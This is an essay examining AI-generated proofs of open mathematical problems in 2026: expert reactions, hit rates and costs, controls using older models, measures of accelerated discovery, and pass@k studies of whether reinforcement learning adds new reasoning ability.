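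Six weeks later, the proof of the full Riemann Hypothesis made the 7/8 bound obsolete, so the quasi-Riemann paper's lasting value now depends mostly on its method. The OpenAI announcement at the start of Levent Alpöge's timeline concerned a "Stepanov determinant", according to thezvi, and Alpöge's own argument also descends from Stepanov's. He may well have learned something from the release, but the timeline doesn't show that he learned the quasi-Riemann paper's method.

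### The Riemann Hypothesis

In March 2026, eight months before Alpöge's announcement, Tao said mathematicians were "pretty sure" that a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis would need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between unconnected areas. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* quotes him. Tao's remark is more valuable than praise after the event because he didn't know what the proof would look like. If he was right, the proof by Alpöge and Claude contains something new. Alpöge's description suggests a new connection rather than a new type of mathematics, since he carries an argument about polynomials over to whole numbers.

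Tao may have been wrong, however. According to thezvi, 35 days before the announcement Tao thought the hypothesis needed something beyond current AI, and he suggested 2050 as the date for a proof. If he misjudged the timing, he may also have misjudged what a proof required.

In the commentary for Epoch AI, Dan Romik of the University of California, Davis, also made a prediction that proved wrong. He expected that for at least a year AI's breakthroughs would have fairly short proofs and would mostly be counterexamples or rare objects. The October release included very long proofs, and most of its results were not counterexamples.

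People have to understand the Riemann proof before they can know whether it is original. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* collects the first reactions. Radziwiłł objected that mathematics is about asking "why?" and that the proof doesn't answer that question. James Maynard, a Fields medallist, thought the proof could rank among the greatest results in mathematics once people properly understood it. The two opinions are compatible, since Maynard was talking about how the proof might be regarded later.

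Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics* reports that Jonathan Keating of Oxford called it "several orders of magnitude more shocking" than the quasi-Riemann result. Brian Conrad of Stanford thought it outrageous to release a proof that its author didn't fully understand. Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* mentions that Conrad had supervised the doctoral thesis of Alessandro Masullo, who was working on a rival proof without AI.

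Understanding has improved since then. By early December, people had cut the 17 million lines of Lean code to 300,000, and in one extreme version to 76,000. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* reports that Fields medallists were starting to understand the argument.

Even if the method turns out to be new, Claude doesn't deserve all the credit. Strogatz thought Alpöge had clearly played a central part in choosing which ideas to explore, and compared him and Claude to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse. Their work would count as collaboration on DeepMind's autonomy scale, whereas OpenAI presents the unit distance proof as autonomous.

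### How far to trust the experts

All these experts knew that a machine had written the proof or helped to write it. Some may have been too generous because they were amazed that a machine could do it, and others too harsh because they resent what AI companies are doing to their field. Peter Scholze, another Fields medallist, generally avoids reading AI-generated text, according to the blog post *End of Civilization News*, so his opinion is missing. A fairer test would mix AI proofs with human ones, hide who wrote each one and ask referees to rate the ideas. The referees for First Proof didn't know which system had written each solution, but they presumably knew that all the solutions were written by AI.

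Hindsight also makes proofs look easier, which may be why the permanent bound struck Robert as routine. On the other hand, a problem can stay open for decades because few people are working on it. Litt thinks that for many problems, one can tell only in retrospect whether a solution did something new or merely scaled up existing ideas or computing power. Experts may therefore need time to recognise a new method, and by then it can seem obvious.

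Some proofs are never judged. Bloom told Quanta Magazine about papers of 100 to 200 pages for which AI wrote the proof, checked it and produced the text, and he said that no human has read them or ever will. People read the quasi-Riemann paper because its problem is famous, but many of the other October manuscripts may go unread.

The writing makes it even harder to judge whether an idea is new, because readers first have to find the idea when the paper doesn't point it out. Yuen complained that the paper on quantum games explains the routine setup at length and then introduces the crucial step, deep in the text, as if it were obvious.

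One reply is that it would be unfair to demand a quicker or more objective verdict on machines, because experts judge human work in much the same way. They know who wrote most papers, hindsight biases them, and they leave many long proofs unread. People can take decades or longer to recognise that a new idea is right. Patel, in *Terence Tao*, points out that Copernicus's model, which used circular orbits, predicted the planets' positions less accurately than the old Earth-centred model. Mathematicians also don't know what makes a person creative, and Litt says it is unclear whether humans have a "secret sauce" at all.

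This is a good argument against double standards, but human authors can give talks, answer questions and say where they got an idea. Tao noted that with the Riemann proof there is at least a human author to consult. Yuen spent about an hour asking ChatGPT why the approach to quantum games made sense and what else it might prove, and found the answers frustrating. Mathematicians also don't normally have to judge hundreds of major claims released on the same day.

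### Why experts may never agree

RAND's June 2025 commentary *We'll Be Arguing for Years* predicted that experts would not reach a consensus about AI discoveries for some time. Researchers can easily produce a correct new result by combining a few known facts. Producing an interesting one is hard, and they judge what is interesting partly by taste and fashion. The commentary therefore predicted that some experts would call an AI's ideas groundbreaking and others would call them obvious.

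That description is fair to the dispute over the permanent but fits the most famous results of 2026 less well, because hardly any expert denies that the Riemann Hypothesis matters. The argument about those results is over method and understanding. The commentary's standard for a more conclusive demonstration is an idea that makes a person say "I get it now" and lets them build on it. The unit distance proof arguably meets this standard, but the Riemann proof had not yet met it by early December.

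Philosophers also disagree about whether a system has to understand what it finds to count as discovering it. Duede and Friedman, in *Epistemic Gaps and the Attribution of (AI) Discovery*, argue that it doesn't. Their example is Jocelyn Bell Burnell, who noticed an odd signal from a radio telescope in 1967. At first she could neither explain it nor tell whether it was significant, but it would be absurd to deny that she discovered pulsars. On their account, a discovery either reveals a gap in knowledge, as hers did, or bridges one by solving a well-defined problem that people couldn't solve before.

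Nearly all the mathematical results of 2026 bridged known gaps, since people had already posed the problems. The unit distance proof may have done more than that, because it also showed that most experts had believed something false. If Duede and Friedman are right, a model can still be said to have discovered a proof that Yuen found hard to follow. But this only settles who gets credit for the discovery. It doesn't show that the method was new, because borrowed techniques can also bridge a gap. Duede and Friedman say explicitly that they aren't claiming AI systems should win prizes.

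### Whether experts can keep learning

In September, soon after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result, 28 Fields medallists published an open letter called "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics", which more than 8,000 colleagues later signed. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems*, the signatories argue that by testing their models on open problems, AI companies risk shutting down lines of research before these have produced new techniques, questions or understanding.

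Yuen's experience supports the letter. He spent years of graduate school on the quantum games problem and says he learned a lot of mathematics from the struggle. Robert similarly complained that the permanent bound would have been a great training project for a student. In a November post quoted by Freedom Bunker's *Top Computer Scientist Warns AI Labs Hiding “Bombshells”* (2026), Aaronson observed that old questions were now getting immediate answers instead of a gradual series of clues. Other mathematicians often build on those clues.

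The unit distance proof is evidence on the other side, since it closed one problem and soon helped people settle another. But the proof is fairly short, and specialists could read and explain it within days. Noga Alon of Princeton, who helped explain it, has solved dozens of Erdős problems. He told Quanta Magazine that he has stopped trying to solve them, because now that AI does "there is no point anymore".

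## Better than the best humans, or only faster, cheaper and broader

When a machine solves a problem that people were working on, it may be better at mathematics than they are, or it may only have solved the problem sooner. On one view the difference hardly matters, because speed, breadth and low cost are enough to count as a leap. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence. Speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can, but much faster. Collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing group or system. Quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. Bostrom thought any one of them could eventually build the other two.

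The Decoder's *Fields Medalist says ChatGPT 5.5 Pro delivered "PhD-level" math research* gives good examples of the kind of speed he meant. Timothy Gowers gave the model open problems about sums of whole numbers, and it solved one in 17 minutes. On a harder version, it took less than an hour to find and prove an idea that greatly improved a bound by Isaac Rajagopal, an MIT student. Rajagopal said he would have been proud to have the idea "after a week or two of pondering". Assuming a 40-hour week, the model was at least 40 to 80 times faster than he would have been. But Rajagopal thought he could have had the idea, and Gowers rated the result as a reasonable chapter of a doctoral thesis.

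Breadth and persistence matter too. An Ars Technica article reposted by SoylentNews (2026) argues that AI models can draw on more past work than any living person and can work through tedious approaches that will probably fail, which people are much less willing to do. Jacob Tsimerman similarly told Scientific American that they can play "for longer and in more treacherous waters" than mathematicians can.

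A fast system could improve on its best work if it keeps and uses what it learns, but not by making the same kind of attempt a million times. The usual objection is that doing more work doesn't make the best work better. Bostrom himself doubted that an office building full of hacks could write a novel equal to one by a lone genius. This objection is strongest when each worker starts from scratch. If workers build on one another's results, extra time can let them achieve things that none of them could have achieved directly, which is more or less how human mathematics got from counting to number fields.

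### Many attempts or a higher ceiling

Suppose a model solves a certain problem with probability *p* on each attempt, and that the attempts are independent. It fails *n* times in a row with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

The table gives this chance for three models.

| Attempts | p = 0.1 | p = 0.001 | p = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.1% | 0% |
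| 10 | 65% | 1% | 0% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 63% | 0% |
| 5,000 | almost 100% | 99.3% | 0% |

If a laboratory announced that its new model had proved a famous conjecture, the published proof would look the same in three different cases. In the first, the old model had a 0.001 chance of finding the proof on each attempt, the new one is no better, and the laboratory ran it 5,000 times. In the second, the chance rose from 0.001 to 0.1, so the new model needs about a hundredth as many attempts, but either model could find the proof. In the third, the old model had no chance and the new one has a chance of 0.1, so the new model can prove something the old one could not.

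Telling them apart requires knowing how many attempts the new model made and how the old model does on the same problem. The old model's failures still can't prove that its chance of success is zero. A model with a 0.3% chance per attempt would fail 1,000 times in a row only about 5% of the time (0.997^1,000), so after 1,000 straight failures a chance above 0.3% is unlikely. But a chance of one in a million remains possible.

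Cost limits how many attempts a model can make. If a model has a chance *p* of solving a problem on each attempt, it needs 1/*p* attempts on average to succeed once. At $300 an attempt, a chance of one in a thousand means an average bill of $300,000, and a chance of one in a billion means $300 billion. Nobody would pay $300 billion, so the second problem is out of reach in practice. A large enough fall in cost can therefore have the same effect as a higher ceiling on ability, at least for problems where *p* is small but not zero.

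Real attempts aren't fully independent either. A model may try the same wrong idea every time, in which case repetition helps less than the formula predicts. A system that carries lessons from one attempt to the next can do better than predicted.

### Hit rates and costs

A hit rate is the number of problems solved divided by the number attempted, including unpublished failures. Most announcements leave out the number attempted. *FrontierMath Erdős* quotes Terence Tao's complaint from a 2026 lecture that "successes are announced and failures are not."

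OpenAI's October release is a partial exception. Its 372 families of results came from about 4,000 problems, which would be a hit rate of 9.3%. The rate falls to about 6% if one counts only the roughly 234 problems that OpenAI considers fully solved, and to about 4% if one counts only the 156 or so main results that had a complete Lean proof in early October. These rates also depend on the mix of easy and hard problems, so they can't be compared directly with a rate from another list.

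If the unsuccessful runs took as long as OpenAI's average of three hours of ChatGPT Pro per result, the whole effort took 12,000 hours, or 32 hours for each family and 77 for each main result with a Lean proof. Failures may well have taken longer than successes, so the true figures are probably higher. The time per result would still be tiny compared with the months or years that a mathematician often spends on an open problem.

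The best controlled figures come from the research group Epoch AI's list of 68 open problems. GPT-6 Astra solved two of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Thomas Bloom picked the problems from the 652 still open on his website, choosing ones whose solution by a person would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. Each model had one attempt per problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours, and had to submit a proof or disproof in Lean. The models had no internet access but could use an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers.

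Astra's two solutions cost $218 and $247. At $300 for each of the 68 attempts, that comes to about $10,000 per solution, which Epoch considers modest for an important open problem. (Epoch didn't know Astra's price when it ran the test and metered the spending too low, so most of the failed attempts actually used around $550. It left out a third solution because that one had cost $405.)

A score of 3% could mean that Astra has a 3% chance on every problem, or that it reliably solves two problems and has almost no chance on the others. Epoch's extra attempts with Astra, some of them with larger budgets, are much closer to the second description:

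| Problem | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | 0 of 172 | none |

If Astra had a 3% chance of success on each attempt, ten successes in ten attempts on Problems 74 and 126 would be practically impossible. If its average chance on the 56 other problems had been even 2%, the chance of 172 straight failures would have been at most about 3%. The evidence on any one of these problems is weak, though, because Astra tried each about three times, and a model with a 20% chance of success fails three times in a row about half the time.

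Repeated attempts alone don't explain Astra's results well. Spending more on each attempt helped somewhat, since four of the successful attempts cost more than $300 each, but the five solutions took over $220,000 in total, or about $44,000 per solution.

Requiring proofs in Lean may also have hidden some successes. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the unit distance proof was 18 pages in ordinary language, but formalizing it later took 1.2 million lines of code, mostly because Lean's library lacked a deep theorem that the proof relies on. A model could find such a proof and still run out of money while formalizing it. Epoch describes AI breakthroughs on problems of this quality as "real but still fairly uncommon".

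By 29 October, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to the benchmark's web page, *FrontierMath Erdős*, and many of these solutions came from OpenAI's October release. Astra never solved 12 of those 17 for Epoch. It had failed repeatedly on 56 problems and left only seven others unsolved, so at least five of the 12 must be among the 56. This is some evidence that OpenAI's newer model can do things that Astra couldn't do with a few more tries, but the two worked under different conditions. For example, OpenAI's model didn't have to finish a Lean proof within Epoch's budget.

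### Older models as controls

In *Dumbo Could Already Fly*, published in The Intrinsic Perspective, the neuroscientist and writer Erik Hoel objects to the excitement over the unit distance result. OpenAI implied that its new model was a step up in ability, he argues, but establishing this would require controls showing that earlier models could not have done the same. Otherwise the result might come from searching through many open problems until one was solved, from something unusually easy about this problem, or from better prompting.

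Hoel asked because the mathematician Xiao Ma had got ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which anyone could pay to use, to reproduce the disproof. Hoel read the transcript and found only small hints from Ma, who told the model that a disproof already existed, asked it for a few profound ideas, and then asked it to develop one. Noam Brown of OpenAI replied that the new model mattered because it made such discoveries easier. Hoel compared this to *Dumbo*, in which a young elephant believes he needs a magic feather to fly. Hoel thought the new model had demonstrated only that it could manage without being told that the problem had a solution.

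That hint may help more than Hoel allows. A person who knows that the conjecture is false won't waste time trying to prove it, and will persist with a difficult construction that otherwise looks hopeless. Choosing which idea to develop can also be a hint, although Hoel points out that the model could pursue every idea in turn. Ma's success also doesn't show how likely GPT-5.5 Pro is to succeed on any one attempt.

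A more careful experiment gives an estimate for a related problem, the sum-product conjecture for real numbers, which four mathematicians disproved in May. Huang (2026), in *Autonomous disproofs of the sum-product conjecture over ℝ with GPT-5.5 Pro*, tested whether a public model from before that disproof could have found one. He used a version from 23 April and turned off web search, so the model couldn't have trained on the human proof or looked it up. He used a fixed series of three prompts to have the model plan a proof, write it and then criticise it. The model produced a correct proof in seven of eight trials, using an average of 132,400 reasoning tokens. In the other trial it got stuck and correctly pointed out the gap.

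GPT-5.5 Pro's seven proofs use several approaches to reach a result that had just impressed the experts. Five multiply a set of special numbers called units by another set, as the human proof does, but they mostly differ in how they deal with repeated products. The other two don't use units and need less number theory.

Huang also gave his model a hint by telling it that the theorem was true and that mathematicians had accepted a proof. He argues that one could remove the hint, using about twice the computing, by having the model try to prove the conjecture in some runs and disprove it in others. That is reasonable for one problem, but somebody who doesn't know which conjectures the model can settle has to try both directions on every candidate, including the ones it will fail on.

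*Stellar Colosseum* (2026) reports another repeat of the unit distance result, using Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro without internet access. A program organised many copies of the model and carried partial results, objections and failed attempts through 15 rounds. The final 22-page draft reached the central structure of OpenAI's solution. The attempts were not independent, and the result suggests that better organisation can partly make up for a weaker model.

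These repeats weaken the case that finding the unit distance proof required abilities that existing models lacked. Several existing models already had some chance of finding it, and OpenAI's internal model probably raised that chance and removed the need for a hint. For that result, "faster and cheaper" fairly describes what the new model added.

In Epoch's results, by contrast, Astra succeeded in all ten attempts on Problems 74 and 126, while the four other models tried each problem once and failed. With a 50% chance of success on each attempt, all eight of their attempts would fail only once in 256 cases. But with an average chance of 30%, all eight would still fail about 6% of the time, so the results don't show that the problems were beyond the older models. A hundred attempts by one older model on one problem would cost at most $30,000, and if they all failed, a success rate above 3%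 would be unlikely. Hoel's demand is therefore affordable, at least for results on this scale.

Running older models can show whether machines are improving. To find out whether they are better than people, researchers also have to measure people.

### What could replace an Elo rating

AlphaZero's strength was easy to express as a rating because it played matches, and ratings are calculated from match results. Mathematicians don't play against models, but one could treat each problem as an opponent and count solving it as a win. By the Elo formula, an opponent that a player beats one time in three is rated 120 points higher than the player. At Epoch's budgets, Astra solved Problems 548 and 571 in one of three attempts each, so both would be rated about 120 points above it, although three attempts are far too few for a reliable figure.

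People are hard to place on this scale. The best mathematicians had failed on all 68 problems, and nobody knows how many times they had tried. When a solver fails every problem, researchers can only put an upper limit on the solver's rating. To compare people and models, they need problems that each sometimes solves and sometimes fails, under known conditions. Olympiads provide such problems, but they stop being useful once models solve nearly all of them.

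A contest with equal budgets would be an obvious improvement. Good Ventures' *Epoch AI — FrontierMath Benchmark Improvements* (2025) records a $70,000 grant partly intended for such a comparison, with teams of mathematicians working on some problems from FrontierMath, Epoch's earlier benchmark. Those problems have known answers, so the comparison could measure who solves hard questions more reliably, but not who can go beyond existing mathematics.

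A contest on open problems would be more revealing. If a mathematician costs $100 an hour, the $10,000 that Astra needed for each solution buys 100 hours of work. A specialist is very unlikely to regularly solve one of Bloom's 68 problems in that time, since specialists had failed on them for decades, so Astra would very probably win at equal cost. The result is less clear if both sides get equal working time, and a whole research community given ten years might still solve problems that Astra never would. The choice of budget therefore largely determines whether the contest measures cost, speed or the limit of what each side can solve.

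#### The age of a problem and the work behind it

A problem's age when AI solved it, which newspapers like to mention, means little by itself, because people may have forgotten the problem. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Bloom writes that many of the Erdős problems AI had solved were obscure and needed only straightforward changes to well-known techniques. He makes exceptions for the unit distance problem and two others, which had been the subject of numerous papers.

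It would be better to weight each solved problem by the effort people had already put into it. When Epoch AI launched an earlier set of unsolved problems in *FrontierMath*, it asked how hard people had already tried to solve them. It now sorts those problems into tiers of significance with help from mathematicians. Prizes are another rough guide. According to Smithsonian Magazine, Erdős offered $300 in 1982 for settling his unit distance conjecture and raised the offer to $500 around 1995.

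The effort people have already put into a problem is informative for the same reason that an older model's failures are. If specialists had made 100 serious attempts on a problem and all had failed, their chance per attempt would probably be below 3%. A model that succeeds in two out of four attempts would then be far better at that problem. Problem 1, which Erdős dated to 1931, might be such a case. It concerns sets of whole numbers, such as {1, 2, 4, 8}, in which no two different selections have the same sum. Astra disproved Erdős's conjecture about how tightly such sets can be packed. Its more expensive disproof cost $1,384, and people had certainly spent more than that on the problem.

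But nobody has counted the human attempts, and most people who worked on the unit distance conjecture were trying to prove it, which doesn't show much about how hard it is to find a counterexample. In his comments for Alon and colleagues, Gowers wrote that he could more easily imagine a model that still lacked some essential mathematical ability finding a counterexample than finding a proof. By October, most of OpenAI's claimed results were not counterexamples, so this reservation applies less to the later work.

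### Whether discovery has accelerated

The rate of discovery is easier to observe. If AI is changing research, the number of discoveries should start to rise faster, whoever gets the credit. METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do, looked for such changes in *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026). It treated January 2026 as the point when an effect might appear. AI agents collected and analysed the data, and METR warns that mistakes probably remain.

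| Field | What METR measured | Before | In 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software security | flaws disclosed in cURL, a file-transfer tool | 9 in 2025 | 36 by 24 June |
| Software security | flaws disclosed in OpenSSL, an encryption library | 6 in 2025 | 39 by 5 August |
| Software security | flaws disclosed in Firefox | 210 in 2025 | 342 by 4 August |
| Mathematics | new combinatorics papers posted online | 368 a month in 2025 | 743 in July |
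| Mathematics | solutions to Ben Green's 100 open problems | just under 2 a year | 3, one of them partial |
| Optimisation | strength of the chess program Stockfish | about 50 Elo points a year | no clear change |
| Optimisation | exponent for matrix multiplication | down 0.0024 since 2010 | no change by August |

METR found a sharp acceleration in the disclosure of software security flaws. AI clearly accounts for much of it in cURL and OpenSSL. In Firefox, only 37 of the 342 flaws are credited to AI, though AI may have helped find others without being credited. Of cURL's 15 AI-credited flaws, 12 were of low severity. The number of flaws exploited by attackers grew by 10% in the first half of 2026 compared with the previous six months, while the number of all reported flaws grew by 45%, although exploitation can lag by months or years. The evidence mostly points to much more searching, which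 has turned up many modest flaws.

METR concluded that mathematical discovery had probably accelerated but that nobody could measure the acceleration well. The number of papers is a poor measure because AI makes papers easier to write. Lists of famous problems are a better measure, but they are short. AI contributed to solving three problems from the lists METR checked, including one where it helped with only the half about non-sofic groups. On a list of 78 problems in computational geometry, METR found no solution credited to AI and no acceleration. The number of solved Erdős problems rose in 2026, but it also rose in 2024, when AI could not easily have caused the increase.

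In optimisation, where people try to make programs faster or more efficient, METR found no clear acceleration in any of seven series. This is surprising because a program can score the results, and reinforcement learning should do well when that is possible. Stockfish has gained roughly 675 Elo points from better software since 2013, none of them credited to AI. In a public race to train a small language model quickly, AI had made five contributions, but they accounted for a small share of the progress.

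METR suggests several explanations. People may have spent more on finding security flaws, and Anthropic alone had promised up to $100 million in credits for its Mythos model for that work. Some fields may be intrinsically harder for language models. Companies may be keeping their algorithmic improvements secret. Optimisation programs that experts have tuned for decades may have few easy improvements left. METR's data can't distinguish between these explanations.

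The note came out before OpenAI's autumn results, which may have sharply changed one of its series, the record exponent for matrix multiplication. If OpenAI's claimed exponent of 9/4 is correct, it lowered the record by about 0.12 in one step, some 50 times as much as the six improvements after 2010 combined. On the other hand, the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki, whom METR quotes, expected in August that AI would solve 99% of current open questions by the end of the year, but three quarters of Bloom's 68 problems were still unsolved in late October.

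Even a dramatic rise in the rate at which problems are solved would mainly be evidence of speed. A thousand competent mathematicians joining the profession would also raise the rate, even if none of them were better than the best people already there. The rise would be evidence of ability beyond that of the best humans only if it occurred on problems that the best people had seriously tried and failed to solve.

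### Is the margin growing?

By the end of 2026, AI systems were almost certainly better than any human at solving clearly stated open problems in mathematics on a fixed budget of a few hundred dollars or a few days. No mathematician has solved several famous problems in different fields within months. AI systems were also improving quickly by this measure. In late summer, four of the five models in Epoch's test solved none of the 68 problems, and two months later a quarter of the problems had been solved.

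The evidence that language models' best work is better than the best human work is weaker, and it varies from problem to problem. The Navier–Stokes problem had a million-dollar prize, but OpenAI's agents may have solved it only a few months or a few years before people would have. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), Martin Hairer says everyone agreed that it would be the next Millennium problem to be solved, and human teams were already getting close. The zeta result in October is a better example, because experts had seen no way to reach it. The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis is also a better example, though accounts differ on how much people guided it. Alpöge says he chose the approach, but in Anthropic's account, which METR quotes, a staff member who isn't a mathematician asked Claude to try the problem and left the mathematical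 choices to the model.

Gowers asked in May whether mathematicians could still find more complex proofs than AI can, and said that even a modest claim in their favour would not be straightforward to demonstrate. The autumn's results make that harder still. If they hold up, AI has probably overtaken the best humans at proving some kinds of theorem, but nobody has measured by how much. In Go, progress could be tracked by rating, which climbed from 3,739 to 5,185. In mathematics, there is something like a series of measurements for AI but not for people, so the claim that the margin is growing rests on AI's rapid progress and on the assumption that people haven't improved nearly as fast.

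That assumption is reasonable for mathematicians working alone, but many mathematicians now use the same models. A team of experts with Astra might solve more of Bloom's problems than Astra alone. Epoch's benchmark doesn't include such teams, or experts without AI, so it doesn't show how many problems either group would solve with 72 hours and a known budget.

The repeats of the unit distance result also lack a human comparison. Ma told GPT-5.5 Pro that the conjecture was false, and it found a counterexample. Nobody gave the same hint to a group of number theorists who hadn't heard the news. If several of them had found the construction within a month, the model's advantage would have been mostly that it was faster and that it searched for a counterexample at all. It is too late to run that experiment on the unit distance problem, but the next time a model disproves a famous conjecture, researchers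 could tell a few specialists that it is false before publishing the proof.

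## Does reinforcement learning reach answers the base model could not

Reinforcement learning may let a language model solve problems its base model could not, or it may only draw out answers the base model could already reach. In the second case, the answers come more from the human text the model first learned from than from its own trial and error. Researchers try to tell which is happening by measuring pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, before and after reinforcement learning.

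### Estimating pass@k

To estimate pass@k for a problem, researchers make *n* attempts, where *n* is at least *k*, and count the *c* correct ones. The estimate is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of *k* attempts that contain no correct one. With ten attempts, two of them correct, there are 252 groups of five, and 56 of these contain neither success. The estimate of pass@5 is therefore 1 − 56/252, or 78%. Statisticians call this estimator unbiased, because it is right on average. A model's score on a benchmark is the average over all the problems.

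Suppose a benchmark has two problems, A and B, and each model attempts each problem 100 times. The base model gets A right 10 times and B right 5 times. The trained model gets A right 60 times and never solves B.

| k | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.5% | 30% |
| 5 | 32% | 50% |
| 10 | 54% | 50% |
| 50 | 99% | 50% |

The trained model scores four times as high as the base model on a single attempt. With nine or more attempts, the base model scores higher because it occasionally solves B.

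### The crossing curves

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found such crossings in almost all their tests. For mathematics, they compared Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion to versions of the same models trained with reinforcement learning. The six benchmarks ranged from school word problems to the 2024 AIME, an American contest for strong school pupils. The values of *k* went up to 128 on most of the larger benchmarks and up to 1,024 on the small, hard ones.

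The trained models scored higher at *k* = 1, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark as *k* rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, which contains many physics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine percentage points at *k* = 128. Results were similar on programming problems and problems with images, although the starting models there had already had some training on instructions.

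Yue and colleagues also trained the 7-billion-parameter model themselves and measured it along the way. These are its scores on 821 mathematics problems that it hadn't trained on:

| Training steps | One attempt | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

After training, the model was nearly three times as likely to solve a problem on its first try, but it could no longer solve about 43 of the 821 problems. In a separate comparison on the 30 AIME problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved.

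Yue and colleagues conclude from such results that the base model limits what a trained model can do. They apply this only to current methods and leave open whether much more training would change it. Reinforce++, one of the six training algorithms they compared, is a small exception. It finished about half a point ahead of the base model at *k* = 256 on all three problem sets, though a difference that small may be chance.

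They also found that a model trained on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, did beat its base model at every *k*. The base model's network could therefore learn to solve more problems, but it did so by imitating a teacher, as AlphaGo did when it copied human experts.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A program that picks one at random has a 64% chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 1,024 attempts. Language models don't guess at random, but a model can make two mistakes that cancel out, and the grading program checks only the final number. Some of the base model's successes at large *k* may therefore be right answers reached by wrong reasoning.

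*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore counted an attempt only if both the answer and the reasoning were correct. It compared the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 with a version trained by reinforcement learning, using up to 1,024 attempts per problem. There were too many solutions to check by hand, so a smaller language model checked each one several times, and the researchers inspected some of its judgments on the hardest problems.

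The base model again caught up with the trained model when only final answers were graded. When the reasoning was graded too, the trained model stayed ahead at every *k* on the AIME problems of 2024 and 2025. The 2025 problems are better evidence because they appeared after the base model's training data ended. The two models differed little on two easier benchmarks, and the training brought no improvement on Minerva.

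Lucky guesses probably explain part of the original result, but it is unclear how much. Yue and colleagues had also checked for them by reading a sample of solutions by hand. They removed the AIME problems that were easy to guess and took the hardest remaining ones that the 7-billion-parameter base model had solved. Excluding one ambiguous case, five of six had at least one sound solution. This sample is tiny, and Wen and colleagues relied on a fallible judge, so neither check is conclusive.

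Wen and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that rewarding correct answers improves reasoning. Suppose the model reasons correctly in 10% of its attempts, and that correct reasoning leads to the right answer 90% of the time and flawed reasoning 20% of the time. The average reward is then 0.27. Correct reasoning earns 0.63 more than that and flawed reasoning 0.07 less, so on average training favours correct reasoning even though only the answer is checked. This works only if the model already reasons correctly some of the time. The argument therefore explains how a model becomes more reliable, which is elicitation, but gives no reason to expect reasoning that the base model never produces.

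### Longer training

Most of the models in these comparisons had trained fairly briefly and on one kind of task. A group at NVIDIA responded with ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning), which trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer and on more varied tasks, with measures to keep its answers diverse. The group reported that this expanded what the model could solve.

*The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), which shares four authors with ProRL, later put that claim to a much larger test. It gave ProRL's models and their starting model 3,404 questions from mathematics, science, programming, logic puzzles and factual knowledge. Each model had at least 1,024 attempts per question, and 16,384 on some puzzles. Four larger models from other projects were tested in the same way. The study counted the questions that each model solved at least once, rather than comparing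 averages.

| Trained model | Solved before and after | Only after training | Only before training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL, version 2 (1.5 billion parameters) | 2,388 | 48 | 175 |
| AceReason-Nemotron (7 billion) | 2,715 | 28 | 56 |
| Skywork-OR1 (7 billion) | 2,685 | 26 | 86 |
| AceReason-Nemotron (14 billion) | 2,418 | 8 | 23 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus (14 billion) | 2,474 | 16 | 23 |

Every model lost more questions than it gained. Some of these changes are due to chance. If a model's true success rate on a question is one in 1,024 both before and after training, 1,024 attempts will produce at least one success 63% of the time. The question will look like a gain 23% of the time and like a loss another 23%. Chance can produce some of ProRL's 48 gains, but it can't easily explain why the losses outnumber them by more than three to one.

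It is easy to mistake greater reliability for new ability. In graph colouring, for example, the task is to colour the points of a network so that no two connected points match. On a hard version, ProRL solved 96% of the problems on the first attempt and its starting model solved only 12%, but with 2,048 attempts per problem both solved all of them. On a puzzle about counting legs, training raised the first-attempt score from 4% to 28%, but with 1,024 attempts the starting model reached 40% and ProRL 30%. On three other kinds of puzzle, ProRL was still ahead at the largest number of attempts tested, which is evidence that training added some new ability.

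ProRL started from a model that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions, so it wasn't strictly a base model. That earlier training may have left less for reinforcement learning to add.

Wu and colleagues also trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter base model on the same problems, one by imitation of worked solutions and the other by reinforcement learning. On Minerva, the reinforcement copy scored 41% with one attempt and the imitation copy scored 36%. With 256 attempts, the imitation copy scored 67%, the base model 63% and the reinforcement copy 55%, so imitation had widened the range of problems the model could solve, while reinforcement learning had narrowed it.

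### Puzzles the base model never solves

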